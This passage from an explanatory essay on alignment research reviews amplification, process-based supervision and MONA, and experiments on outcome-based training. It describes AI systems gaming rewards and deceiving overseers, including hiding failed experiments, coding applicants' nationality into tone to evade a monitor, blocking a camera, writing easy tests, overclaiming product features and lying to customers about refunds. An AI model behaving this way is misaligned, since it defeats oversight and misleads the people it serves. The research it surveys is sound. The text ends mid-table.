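The two designs are more alike than they appear in the table. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, developers would learn a reward function from the amplified system and then train the model to maximise it. That would be reinforcement learning against a judge, as in Agent-3's training. The judge would be H with a team of AI helpers, and the standard of success would still come from H.

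Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats imitative amplification and approval-based amplification as separate methods. Imitative amplification trains the model to give the answer that the amplified system would give, while approval-based amplification trains it to give the answer that the amplified system approves of most.

Hubinger compares what each method would produce if training worked perfectly. Training by imitation would produce the equivalent of an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Whether HCH is safe depends on the people in it and their instructions. Training on approval would produce a tree in which people alternate with models trying to win their approval. Showing that this tree is safe is much harder.

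For example, the models might offer ideas that sound convincing but are wrong. Hubinger points out that developers would soon notice ideas that fail quickly, but ideas that take years to fail could make the approval-based method look better than it is. Rewarding approval also directly rewards the model for fooling H, which could make it more likely to deceive and to hide facts when H inspects it. This is the same argument as the one about concealed failure, except that the judge is better equipped.

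A commenter on Cotra's account likewise argued that imitating H and the helpers is safe but maximising a reward from them is not, so the two designs should have different names. Another reader asked whether an assistant rewarded for reasonable choices would create situations that made its choices look especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a public threat to be seen defeating it.

One reply was to reward each step by how much it improves the situation in H's opinion. If $V(s_t)$ is how good the situation seems to H at step $t$, the reward is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Staging the threat then costs the assistant as much as defeating it earns. Over a whole task, however, these rewards add up to

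$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

The starting point is fixed, so the total reward depends only on how good things look to H at the end, which makes it outcome-based. The remaining defence was to apply the reward only over short periods and have H score actions that H understands, instead of waiting to see how they turn out.

Christiano nevertheless came to prefer approval for the distillation step, partly because he saw a serious problem with imitation. Once H has enough help, the team may do things that the model is too small to reproduce, and the model's closest imitation of a good answer isn't necessarily good. Suppose the team writes, "We checked the budget against all 40 receipts." A model that cannot check 40 receipts may still learn to write that sentence, which would then be false even though nobody rewarded deception. Wei Dai, a frequent critic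 of the proposal, suggested that the team could simplify its answers to suit the model, as a teacher does for a child.

Christiano also stressed that the judge would be a person with a team of AIs, because a person alone wouldn't understand what the model was doing. The earlier inequality shows why this could matter. With a reward of 0.2 for admitting failure and a penalty of 1 for a detected fake, concealment has the higher expected reward if the judge catches fewer than 40% of fakes. Suppose H alone catches 20%. If ten helpers each check a different part of the work and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing the fake, the team catches $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 72%, so admitting failure now has the higher expected reward. The helpers don't improve detection if they all miss the same fakes as H.

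A good judge also needs to know what the model knows, a requirement that Christiano called informed oversight. He gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can accept the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up many of the things their AI could do. A judge that approves only actions whose benefits it can foresee makes the model less useful, but one that approves proposals because similar ones have worked before is judging by results again.

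Hubinger mentions one way to make approval behave like imitation, which is for H to decide on an answer before seeing the model's and then score how close the two are. He has been sceptical of it because reading the model's answer could change how H thinks about the score. The method would also lose the main attraction of approval, that a person can often recognise a good idea without being able to produce it.

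### Can people split up hard problems?

Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems* (2018), listed several possible fatal flaws. One was that some important parts of human thinking might be too large for a model to learn safely, but also impossible to split safely into smaller parts.

Creative insight is a plausible example of a task that H cannot divide among assistants, because H may not know how the insight arises. A mathematician may think about a problem for months before a solution suddenly comes to mind, and be unable to say what happened in between. Translation raises a similar problem, because much of a translator's skill is a feel for the language that nobody could write down as a procedure. Christiano accepted that such cases might not have a clean answer, and said he was mainly trying to compete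 with reinforcement learning.

Christiano and colleagues answer part of this worry by pointing out that the next model can still learn from ten copies working together even if they do only 10% better than one copy. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the office politics of a human organisation. The finished model doesn't have to split problems, since it may learn to solve them in a completely different way. So the method could plausibly work on many tasks that people find awkward to divide. But it still needs some helpful way to divide each task, which was already available for the five puzzles.

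Splitting a task can also hide what the whole system is doing. Wei Dai won $5,000 of the prize for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument about security amplification. He argued that even if no copy sees enough to be corrupted, a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run any computation its input describes, including a harmful one. William Saunders added that giving each copy less information might make such an attack harder for the system to notice.

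Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He gave the example of a crowd of well-meaning people training a neural network by hand, each doing a small piece of arithmetic. They wouldn't understand the network or know whether somebody meant to use it for good or evil. Yudkowsky concluded that a system of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned, and that Christiano needed a narrower assumption that was true. More broadly, he complained that Christiano's answers to separate objections didn't seem to fit together into one concrete, workable design.

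Yudkowsky's objection implies that truthful answers can add up to a misleading report. If 100 copies each summarise one experiment accurately, but H asks only about the experiments that worked, the report will be misleading even though every summary is true. H could prevent this by asking how many experiments failed, but only if H knows that the question matters. In a large job, the person who combines the answers may be many steps away from the copy that saw the failures.

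### Can training copy honesty safely?

Even if the amplified system is perfectly honest, the model that learns from it might not be. Supervised learning rewards the model for matching the system's answers to the training questions, and a model could match all of them for reasons that lead it to behave differently elsewhere. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal considered safe distillation its hardest challenge. The 2018 experiments didn't address this problem. They used puzzles where the researchers could check the model's answers to tell whether it had learned the right thing.

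Christiano thought three kinds of research might help: searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, proving facts about its behaviour, and building tools to see what happens inside it. He said that all three felt very difficult but that he hadn't seen a convincing reason to give up. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was optimistic about these methods, while MIRI was pessimistic. MIRI also thought his proposals for what to reward only obscured the core difficulties, but Christiano wasn't yet convinced that a deep core difficulty existed.

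Hubinger suggests having the amplified system inspect the model for deception each time the training target changes. The advantage is that the inspector is always at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate. But the model might become stronger than its teachers by finding a more efficient way to do what they do, and hiding deception might be easier than detecting it. A developer could also train the model to pass the inspection, which would push against deception from the start, but the model might then learn to pass without being safe.

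Competition with other developers makes all of this harder. Christiano estimated that a safe system would have to be about 90% as efficient as its unsafe rivals, or companies would be tempted to use the rivals instead. The participant who worried about distillation thought a safe system was unlikely to reach that level. If distillation used only supervised learning that people could trust, this person saw a 3% chance that building an aligned AGI would take at most 1.2 times as long as building an unrestricted one, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much capability a cautious developer might have to give up.

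Christiano wrote in 2017 that there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train safe versions of the best reinforcement-learning systems of a common type. He presented the proposal as an approach with many missing pieces.

### What became of the programme

When Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, Christiano had left OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on aligning language models. He was at the Alignment Research Center, still looking for ways to align future machine-learning systems.

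The published methods for training reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 have followed expert iteration more closely than Christiano's design. This was practical for DeepSeek because its method worked very well on checkable tasks without anyone having to solve the problems of decomposition or informed oversight.

Researchers still pursue Christiano's idea of giving the judge AI helpers, now called scalable or amplified oversight. They often use debate, in which AIs point out flaws in each other's arguments to a judge. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses scalable oversight to monitor Agent-3 after training it to produce impressive results. Christiano instead wanted the amplified human to supply the training signal itself, so that the model would have less to hide from later monitoring.

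## Rewarding steps instead of results: the mathematics experiments and MONA

Christiano's narrow reinforcement learning, in which a person scores each choice an assistant makes, doesn't depend on the rest of his design. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun made a general case for this kind of training in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They gave most of the credit for their ideas to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind.

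People often trust work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can check whether each study was randomised, covered people like them and had glaring flaws. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to train AI on steps like these, because the results of a long-range forecast or a policy decision usually arrive too late to train on.

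Stuhlmüller and Byun also thought process-based training would be safer. A business adviser trained on eventual returns learns whatever raises the recorded returns, which could include corrupting the records. A process-based adviser learns to suggest decisions that look good beforehand to a supervisor, who has AI tools to examine them. But Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure to go back to training on results. If a system consists of parts that people understand, a developer can almost always raise its overall score by training all the parts together, but the parts then stop doing what their labels suggest. DeepSeek moved in the direction they feared when it trained R1 without step rewards, though it did so for practical reasons.

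### Two ideas under one name

People use "process-based" for two changes to training, and a developer can make either one without the other. In step scoring, a judge marks each step on its own merits, while in myopic training a step earns no reward from anything that happens after it.

Suppose the agent has to speed up a slow program, and it first writes a speed test and then edits the program. A judge gives a representative test 0.9 and an easy test 0.7. The edit that follows scores 0.4 on the representative test and 1.0 on the easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the edit's score to the reward for choosing the test, so the representative test gets a total of 1.3 and the easy test gets 1.7. Training therefore favours the easy test, even though the judge scored every step and gave that test the lower score. Myopic training rewards the choice of test using only the judge's score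 for the test itself, so it favours the representative one.

### Step scores in mathematics

The best-known early experiments were mainly about step scoring. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-weight model on grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check 200 solutions with correct final answers per model for faulty steps, because a program that only compares answers would miss them.

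In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those whose final number matched the known answer. This is a form of expert iteration. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate solutions that people had written. At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a model trained to judge solutions picked one.

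| Training | Who picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Judge trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human steps | Judge trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | Judge trained on final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
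| Imitation, then reward for good steps | Judge trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows give the simplest comparison. The two models got nearly the same share of answers right, but the one that learned only from right answers had faulty reasoning behind almost twice as many of its right answers. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates of faulty reasoning are 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only faults that both raters saw, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting any fault that either rater saw.

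The model in the fifth row first learned to imitate human steps, then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Its reasoning was about as sound as that of the model rewarded for good steps. Uesato and colleagues give 12.4% as the lowest rate of faulty reasoning for models rewarded directly for final answers, but that figure is for a model that never learned from human-written steps. So rewarding results did not ruin good reasoning that was already there, at least over a few rounds on easy problems. This fits the earlier point that a habit that starts out rare may stay rare.

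Uesato and colleagues also found that the outputs of a judge trained only on whether final answers were right matched people's step-by-step marks more closely than the final-answer labels it was trained on. A plausible reason is that in grade-school arithmetic a wrong step rarely leads to the right number, so checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. They warned that the effect might be specific to this set of problems. There is less cause to expect it in research, where a result can look right for many bad reasons.

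Faulty reasoning is also not the same as dishonesty. A model that writes a wrong step may believe it, and nobody checked whether the models would have answered differently elsewhere. The experiment shows that judging only results can leave errors in the reasoning uncorrected, but it doesn't show that this rewards lying.

OpenAI tried step scoring on harder problems the next year. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to mark individual steps in a GPT-4 model's solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They collected 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. They mostly chose solutions that their best judge rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the judge had misjudged at least one step in each. They then trained a new judge to predict the marks.

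The judge scores a solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying those probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%, but if one of those steps is at 10% instead, the score falls to about 6%. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, the judge picked the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each problem, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent school and competition exams, where it picked from 100 attempts, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

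Those two judges were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of mark differed. Marking each step worked better there too, partly because checking only the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

This is strong evidence that step marks make a better judge, but it is little evidence of what happens when a model trains against that judge. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. In the amplify-and-distill loop, this amounts to amplifying without distilling, so the model had no opportunity to learn which bad steps the judge would miss. Their 78.2% also counts every solution with the right final answer, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

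### Where step scores come from

Marking 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, so developers soon looked for ways to avoid it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, called Math-Shepherd. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations reach it, the step scores 0.75.

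That is an outcome-based reward spread over the steps. A false statement scores well if the model usually recovers from it or ignores it. A step that hides a failed experiment would also score well if the judge usually accepts the finished report as true.

Developers of agents may have little choice but to reward results. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Trained step judges can also be gamed, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding them, and they may do badly on harder work than they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically did badly on mathematics beyond the grade-school and MATH problems.

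### A theorem about data, and what it assumes

R1's success suggests that a model can learn to reason well without step scores. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) gave a theoretical reason in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proving that, under standard assumptions, the data needed to learn from total scores exceeds the data needed to learn from step scores by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

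The method resembles working out prices from supermarket receipts. Somebody who has enough receipts showing the items and the total, but no individual prices, can find prices that make all the totals come out right. Jia and colleagues likewise fit a score for each step so that the steps add up to the recorded totals, then train on the fitted scores. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of any new policy is at most about

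$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules considered, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures how much more often the new policy takes some action in some situation than the policy that produced the records did.

The theorem's advance is in the size of $C$. Suppose a task consists of 20 unrelated yes-or-no choices, the recorded choices were made by coin flips, and the new policy always chooses yes. The full sequence of 20 yeses is then about a million times as common under the new policy as in the records, but each single yes is only twice as common. Researchers had thought that learning from totals might depend on the ratio for full sequences, but the theorem shows that it depends on the ratio for single choices.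 For a language model, whose situation at each step includes everything written so far, $C$ can be as large as the full-sequence ratio, but the usual guarantees for step scores then weaken as well.

None of this settles the question about honesty, because the theorem concerns how much data a developer needs when the scores are true. Its proof assumes that every total is the sum of the true step scores. Even the grade-school problems break this assumption, since a solution with a wrong step and a right answer gets the same label as a flawless one. Agent-3's training goes wrong because some of the scores are false. If a judge passes concealed failures as successes, the fitted scores will give credit to the step that concealed the failure.

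### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took up the idea of myopic training at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes an agent in situation $s_i$ towards the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

The sum adds up all later rewards, and $\gamma$ can give distant ones less weight. MONA removes the sum and puts an overseer's opinion in its place:

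$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps seem sensible to the overseer at the time.

The overseer may think for as long as it likes, ask the agent to explain itself or commission a research project, but it must not wait to see what the action leads to. MONA also never adds up the rewards for separate steps, so it avoids the problem with rewarding an assistant for each improvement in the situation, which amounted to rewarding it for how good things looked at the end.

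Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high score, from multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions earn a high score only in combination. MONA targets the multi-step kind. The researchers built three test environments and used the same scores for ordinary training and MONA in each, so the two methods differed only in how reward flowed back to earlier steps.

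In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. If the problem were to check whether a triangle is isosceles, for example, ten correct tests could all use isosceles triangles, and a program that always returns "true" would pass them. Ordinary training led to tests like these, and the model earned high measured reward but did poorly on separate tests the researchers had held back. MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs.

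The researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it tried. But the result was consistent over ten runs of each method, and the models trained with MONA also tried the easy-test strategy during training without adopting it.

**Hiding information from a monitor.** The loan environment is closer to Agent-3's kind of dishonesty. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten version. The researchers used synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

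Under ordinary training, the model's decisions became nearly perfect, which should have been impossible without information about nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but expressed doubts about the disposable income of an otherwise identical English teacher. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 70%, and the swap did not affect its score.

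This is good evidence that step scoring alone isn't enough, since a judge scored the rewriting step throughout. It is weaker evidence that a penalty teaches a model to hide things. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and it still used the coded tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it found the indirect method first.

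The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each rewritten application, and used that copy's score as the approval instead. The coded tone came back, because a rewrite that nudged the frozen copy towards the right answer now received a higher reward. Math-Shepherd scores steps in a similar way, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out methods of that type for MONA.

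**Blocking a camera.** In the third environment, an agent in a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that the ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. For MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

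That MONA agent had perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath's new experiments replaced this with approval from a trained judge, which is what a real developer would have. The best version never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so these runs don't yet show whether a trained judge would keep MONA safe.

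### How much ability would it cost?

Steven Byrnes argued in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), eighteen months before MONA appeared, that such training might leave an advanced AI unable to do anything significant. He was discussing a version of the idea that the writer Holden Karnofsky had explained to him, and a MONA author later confirmed that it was the same idea as MONA's.

This training rewards the AI for making each step look good to an overseer who hasn't been working on the project, whether or not the project succeeds. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory tempers steel at. Even if this is the right question, training can produce it only if the overseer can pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals, which could mean redoing much of the design work.

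Steps that gather information are even harder to judge. Suppose the AI says it is unsure about a laser safety standard and asks to buy a copy for $225. The overseer can judge whether a reasonable person would be unsure, but can't tell whether the AI really is. Training will therefore favour purchases that seem likely to clear up the AI's confusion, whether or not the AI is confused. Byrnes adds that nothing in the method makes the AI report its uncertainty honestly.

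Rewarding steps can also rule out good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. Top players at first took AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol for a blunder, and an overseer that approved only moves it understood would have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues use the same example and agree that MONA would probably never find such a move.

The MONA paper argues that the loss may be worth accepting. In Go the score is exact, so a baffling move that wins is a good move, but when the score can be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may only have fooled the judge. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems and presents it as preparation for much more capable ones.

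They also show that MONA can do better than imitation. If approval equals the value that an expert would go on to achieve after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert:

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\;\ge\;V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

At every step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The proof that this can only help requires an overseer that knows exactly how good each action would be in that case, and Byrnes objects that the overseer won't know this.

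In the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, one commenter suggested using copies of the agent with more time to think as judges, "like IDA", and asked whether the agent would learn to fool them. Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a mistaken click on the menu, but would then see the mistake and approve going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Shah also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click. Another commenter proposed having AIs debate each step in front of a human, who would prefer several understandable steps to one leap they couldn't follow.

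These replies work best for tasks like booking a table, where an overseer can quickly review the whole history. Debate might supply some of the context that the aeroplane's overseer lacks. None of the replies addresses the laser standard, where the overseer doesn't know what the AI itself knows.

The grade-school experiment offers a little evidence that rewarding steps instead of results can work with only a small loss of accuracy. In their most process-based run, Uesato and colleagues treated every step as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, a judge picked one, and the solution continued from there. This is close to myopic training. The final-answer error was 12.9%, against 12.7% for the best of their other methods. But the people who trained the judge could see the reference solutions, which no overseer of original research will have.

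Byrnes was unsure how widely his objection applies. It depends on his expectation that advanced AI will learn roughly the way a brain does, and he warned that it might not apply to language models. He also allowed that the drawback might not exist for the systems of 2023.

### What would change for Agent-3

OpenBrain could apply step scoring by having judges read each research project's log. If they saw Agent-3 run 30 analyses and report only the one that worked, they could mark it down for p-hacking. But if each step's reward still depended partly on the final score for impressive research, training would favour steps that look proper and lead to an impressive result. The loan model learned to take such steps while being monitored.

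MONA would remove part of that incentive. Suppose Agent-3 chooses a weak method in the first week to compare its new method against, and in the fourth week reports a huge improvement. Ordinary training would reinforce that choice because the final report was impressive. Under MONA, the reward for the choice would depend only on an overseer's judgment of it in the first week, before there were any results.

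OpenBrain would also have to change its amplification step, though this is an inference from the two procedures. Keeping whole successful attempts and training the model to copy them rewards early steps for late results, even if the reinforcement learning is myopic. Choosing among candidates for each step, as Uesato and colleagues did, would avoid this.

Distillation is harder for MONA to handle because it compresses many steps into one. A misleading choice and the claim that exploits it can then fall within the same step, where MONA gives no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. But OpenBrain wants each step to accomplish as much as possible, and Agent-3 thinks within each step in neuralese, which the overseer can't read.

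Even with small steps, much of the dishonesty would remain, because Agent-3 can flatter a user or invent a table of data in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy. The earlier arithmetic about concealed failure applies unchanged to the step in which Agent-3 writes its report.

Byrnes expects explanations written for an overseer to turn gradually into manipulation, and into disinformation where the overseer can't check them. He agrees with Karnofsky that this is much less dangerous than training an AI to seek power in the world, which is the problem Karnofsky mainly wanted to solve. Karnofsky also thinks an AI that has never earned reward by pursuing unintended results is noticeably less likely to develop goals like Agent-4's. Byrnes disagrees, because he thinks such goals could still form during the long stretches of thinking between steps.

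OpenBrain would still need an overseer that catches enough dishonest claims in the final report for honesty to earn more reward. The overseer might be able to check claims about data if it had the experiment's logs and time to rerun some of the experiment. But it has no log it can read to check claims about what Agent-3 believes or how sure Agent-3 is.

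## Experiments on whether reward for results makes models mislead people

An overseer who cannot check a claim has to go by how convincing it sounds, so training might teach a model to sound convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's ratings scores the model's outputs.

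### Judging answers and programs against the clock

In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward model had learned either from people's judgments of such arguments or from users' general preferences between chatbots. In the programming task, another small model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple.

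People then judged work from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong work that people accepted, before and after |
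|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the readers did worse than random guessing. The earlier arithmetic about concealed failure used a fixed detection rate for the judge, but here training reduced the share of wrong programs that people caught from about 70% to 52%. The programs written after training were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which those programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

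Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. Both kinds of reward depended only on the result, so the difference came from how well the judge could recognise a good result.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the study's reading task. The study's code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In roughly 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whichever answer was right.

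They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and its judge the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the same critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team, who argued that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that real evaluators don't have time to check long references either. This is a fair defence of using a weak judge, but a poorer one of making the language model argue for an answer about a passage it had mostly not seen, with no option to say so.

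Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human judges. They found text missing from the programming task too, including about 30% of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The programming task is therefore now the better evidence. The reading task still shows that a persuasive argument can fool someone who has the passage but only three minutes. But it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments when a model could earn reward by being right.

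### Rewarding satisfied customers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models trained for users' immediate satisfaction. A shop assistant can please a customer by promising a feature that the product lacks, because the customer only finds out later. In the study's simulated shop, the assistant had information about each product, while the customer could see only the price. In some cases the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in others it showed that the product didn't, and in the rest it left this out.

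| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, a customer who believed a "yes" would have been right 73% of the time before training. After training, that falls to 39%, because the assistant had learned to say yes to almost everyone.

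Liang and colleagues also compared the model's claims with what it seemed to believe. They posed the same question as a multiple-choice item and recorded the probability $p$ that the model gave to the statement being true. If $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and the model's yes-or-no claims, their "Bullshit Index" is

$$1-|r|$$

An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the model's beliefs, though a model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0. An index near 1 means the claims are almost unrelated to those beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's estimates of the truth did not get much worse, but its claims followed them less closely. This is better evidence of dishonesty than the reading task provides, because many of the false claims contradicted information the model had.

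The training also made half-truths more common and more damaging. For example, an investment assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. In the shop, half-truths did nearly twice as much harm to customers' purchases after the training.

These were small models in an artificial shop, and another AI classified their claims. The reward was also very easy to exploit, because the customer rated the conversation before learning anything about the product. The results are good evidence about training on immediate satisfaction, but much weaker evidence about training on a reward that depends on whether the product worked.

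### Whether reasoning admits what drove the answer

A model can also mislead by leaving the real reason for its answer out of its written reasoning. Anthropic researchers tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

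They then tracked a model during outcome-based training on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The share of cases in which its reasoning disclosed its use of the hint rose steeply at first, then levelled off at 28% on a test of general knowledge and 20% on a harder science test.

One plausible explanation is that relying on its reasoning helps a model solve hard problems, so rewarding right answers strengthens that reliance up to a point. But the reward did not require the model to mention a hint. In another part of the study, the researchers trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

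This kind of silence isn't always deliberate, since a model may not register what influenced it. But the open models examined in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) often mentioned a misleading hint in their reasoning and left it out of their answer. They did so in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of the 12 models. They did the reverse in only 0.5% of cases and mentioned the hint in neither place in 11.8%.

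Leaving the hint out of the answer after mentioning it in the reasoning is dishonest by the definition used so far. But the study compared finished models, so it cannot show whether outcome-based training caused the omission. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning much more often than those in Anthropic's study, but this doesn't show that models have improved since then, because the two studies used different models and hints.

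### Training an agent to withhold refunds

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment with a customer-service agent whose company would rather not pay. The researchers wrote 112 cases about matters such as refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. In 64 of them, a written rule entitled the customer to what they asked for.

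Before each conversation, the agent answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The researchers scored it for deception only if it answered correctly. The agent then received a private note saying, for example, that cash refunds would count against its performance. The note never mentioned lying. Another AI played the customer, who could look up the policy. A third AI checked the conversation for false claims and had to support each finding with an exact quotation from the agent.

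Eighteen models behaved very differently under this pressure. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the conversations. Without the private note, none of the 16 models with published figures lied more than about 2% of the time, so the lies were mostly a response to the incentive. Some lies, such as an invented deadline, concerned side issues that the opening question didn't cover.

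The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in several ways. In one, the model made many attempts and learned to imitate those that earned the reward, which amounts to one round of the amplify-and-distill loop. In another, it learned from complete conversations through reinforcement learning.

| What earned the reward | Method | Lied before | Lied after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
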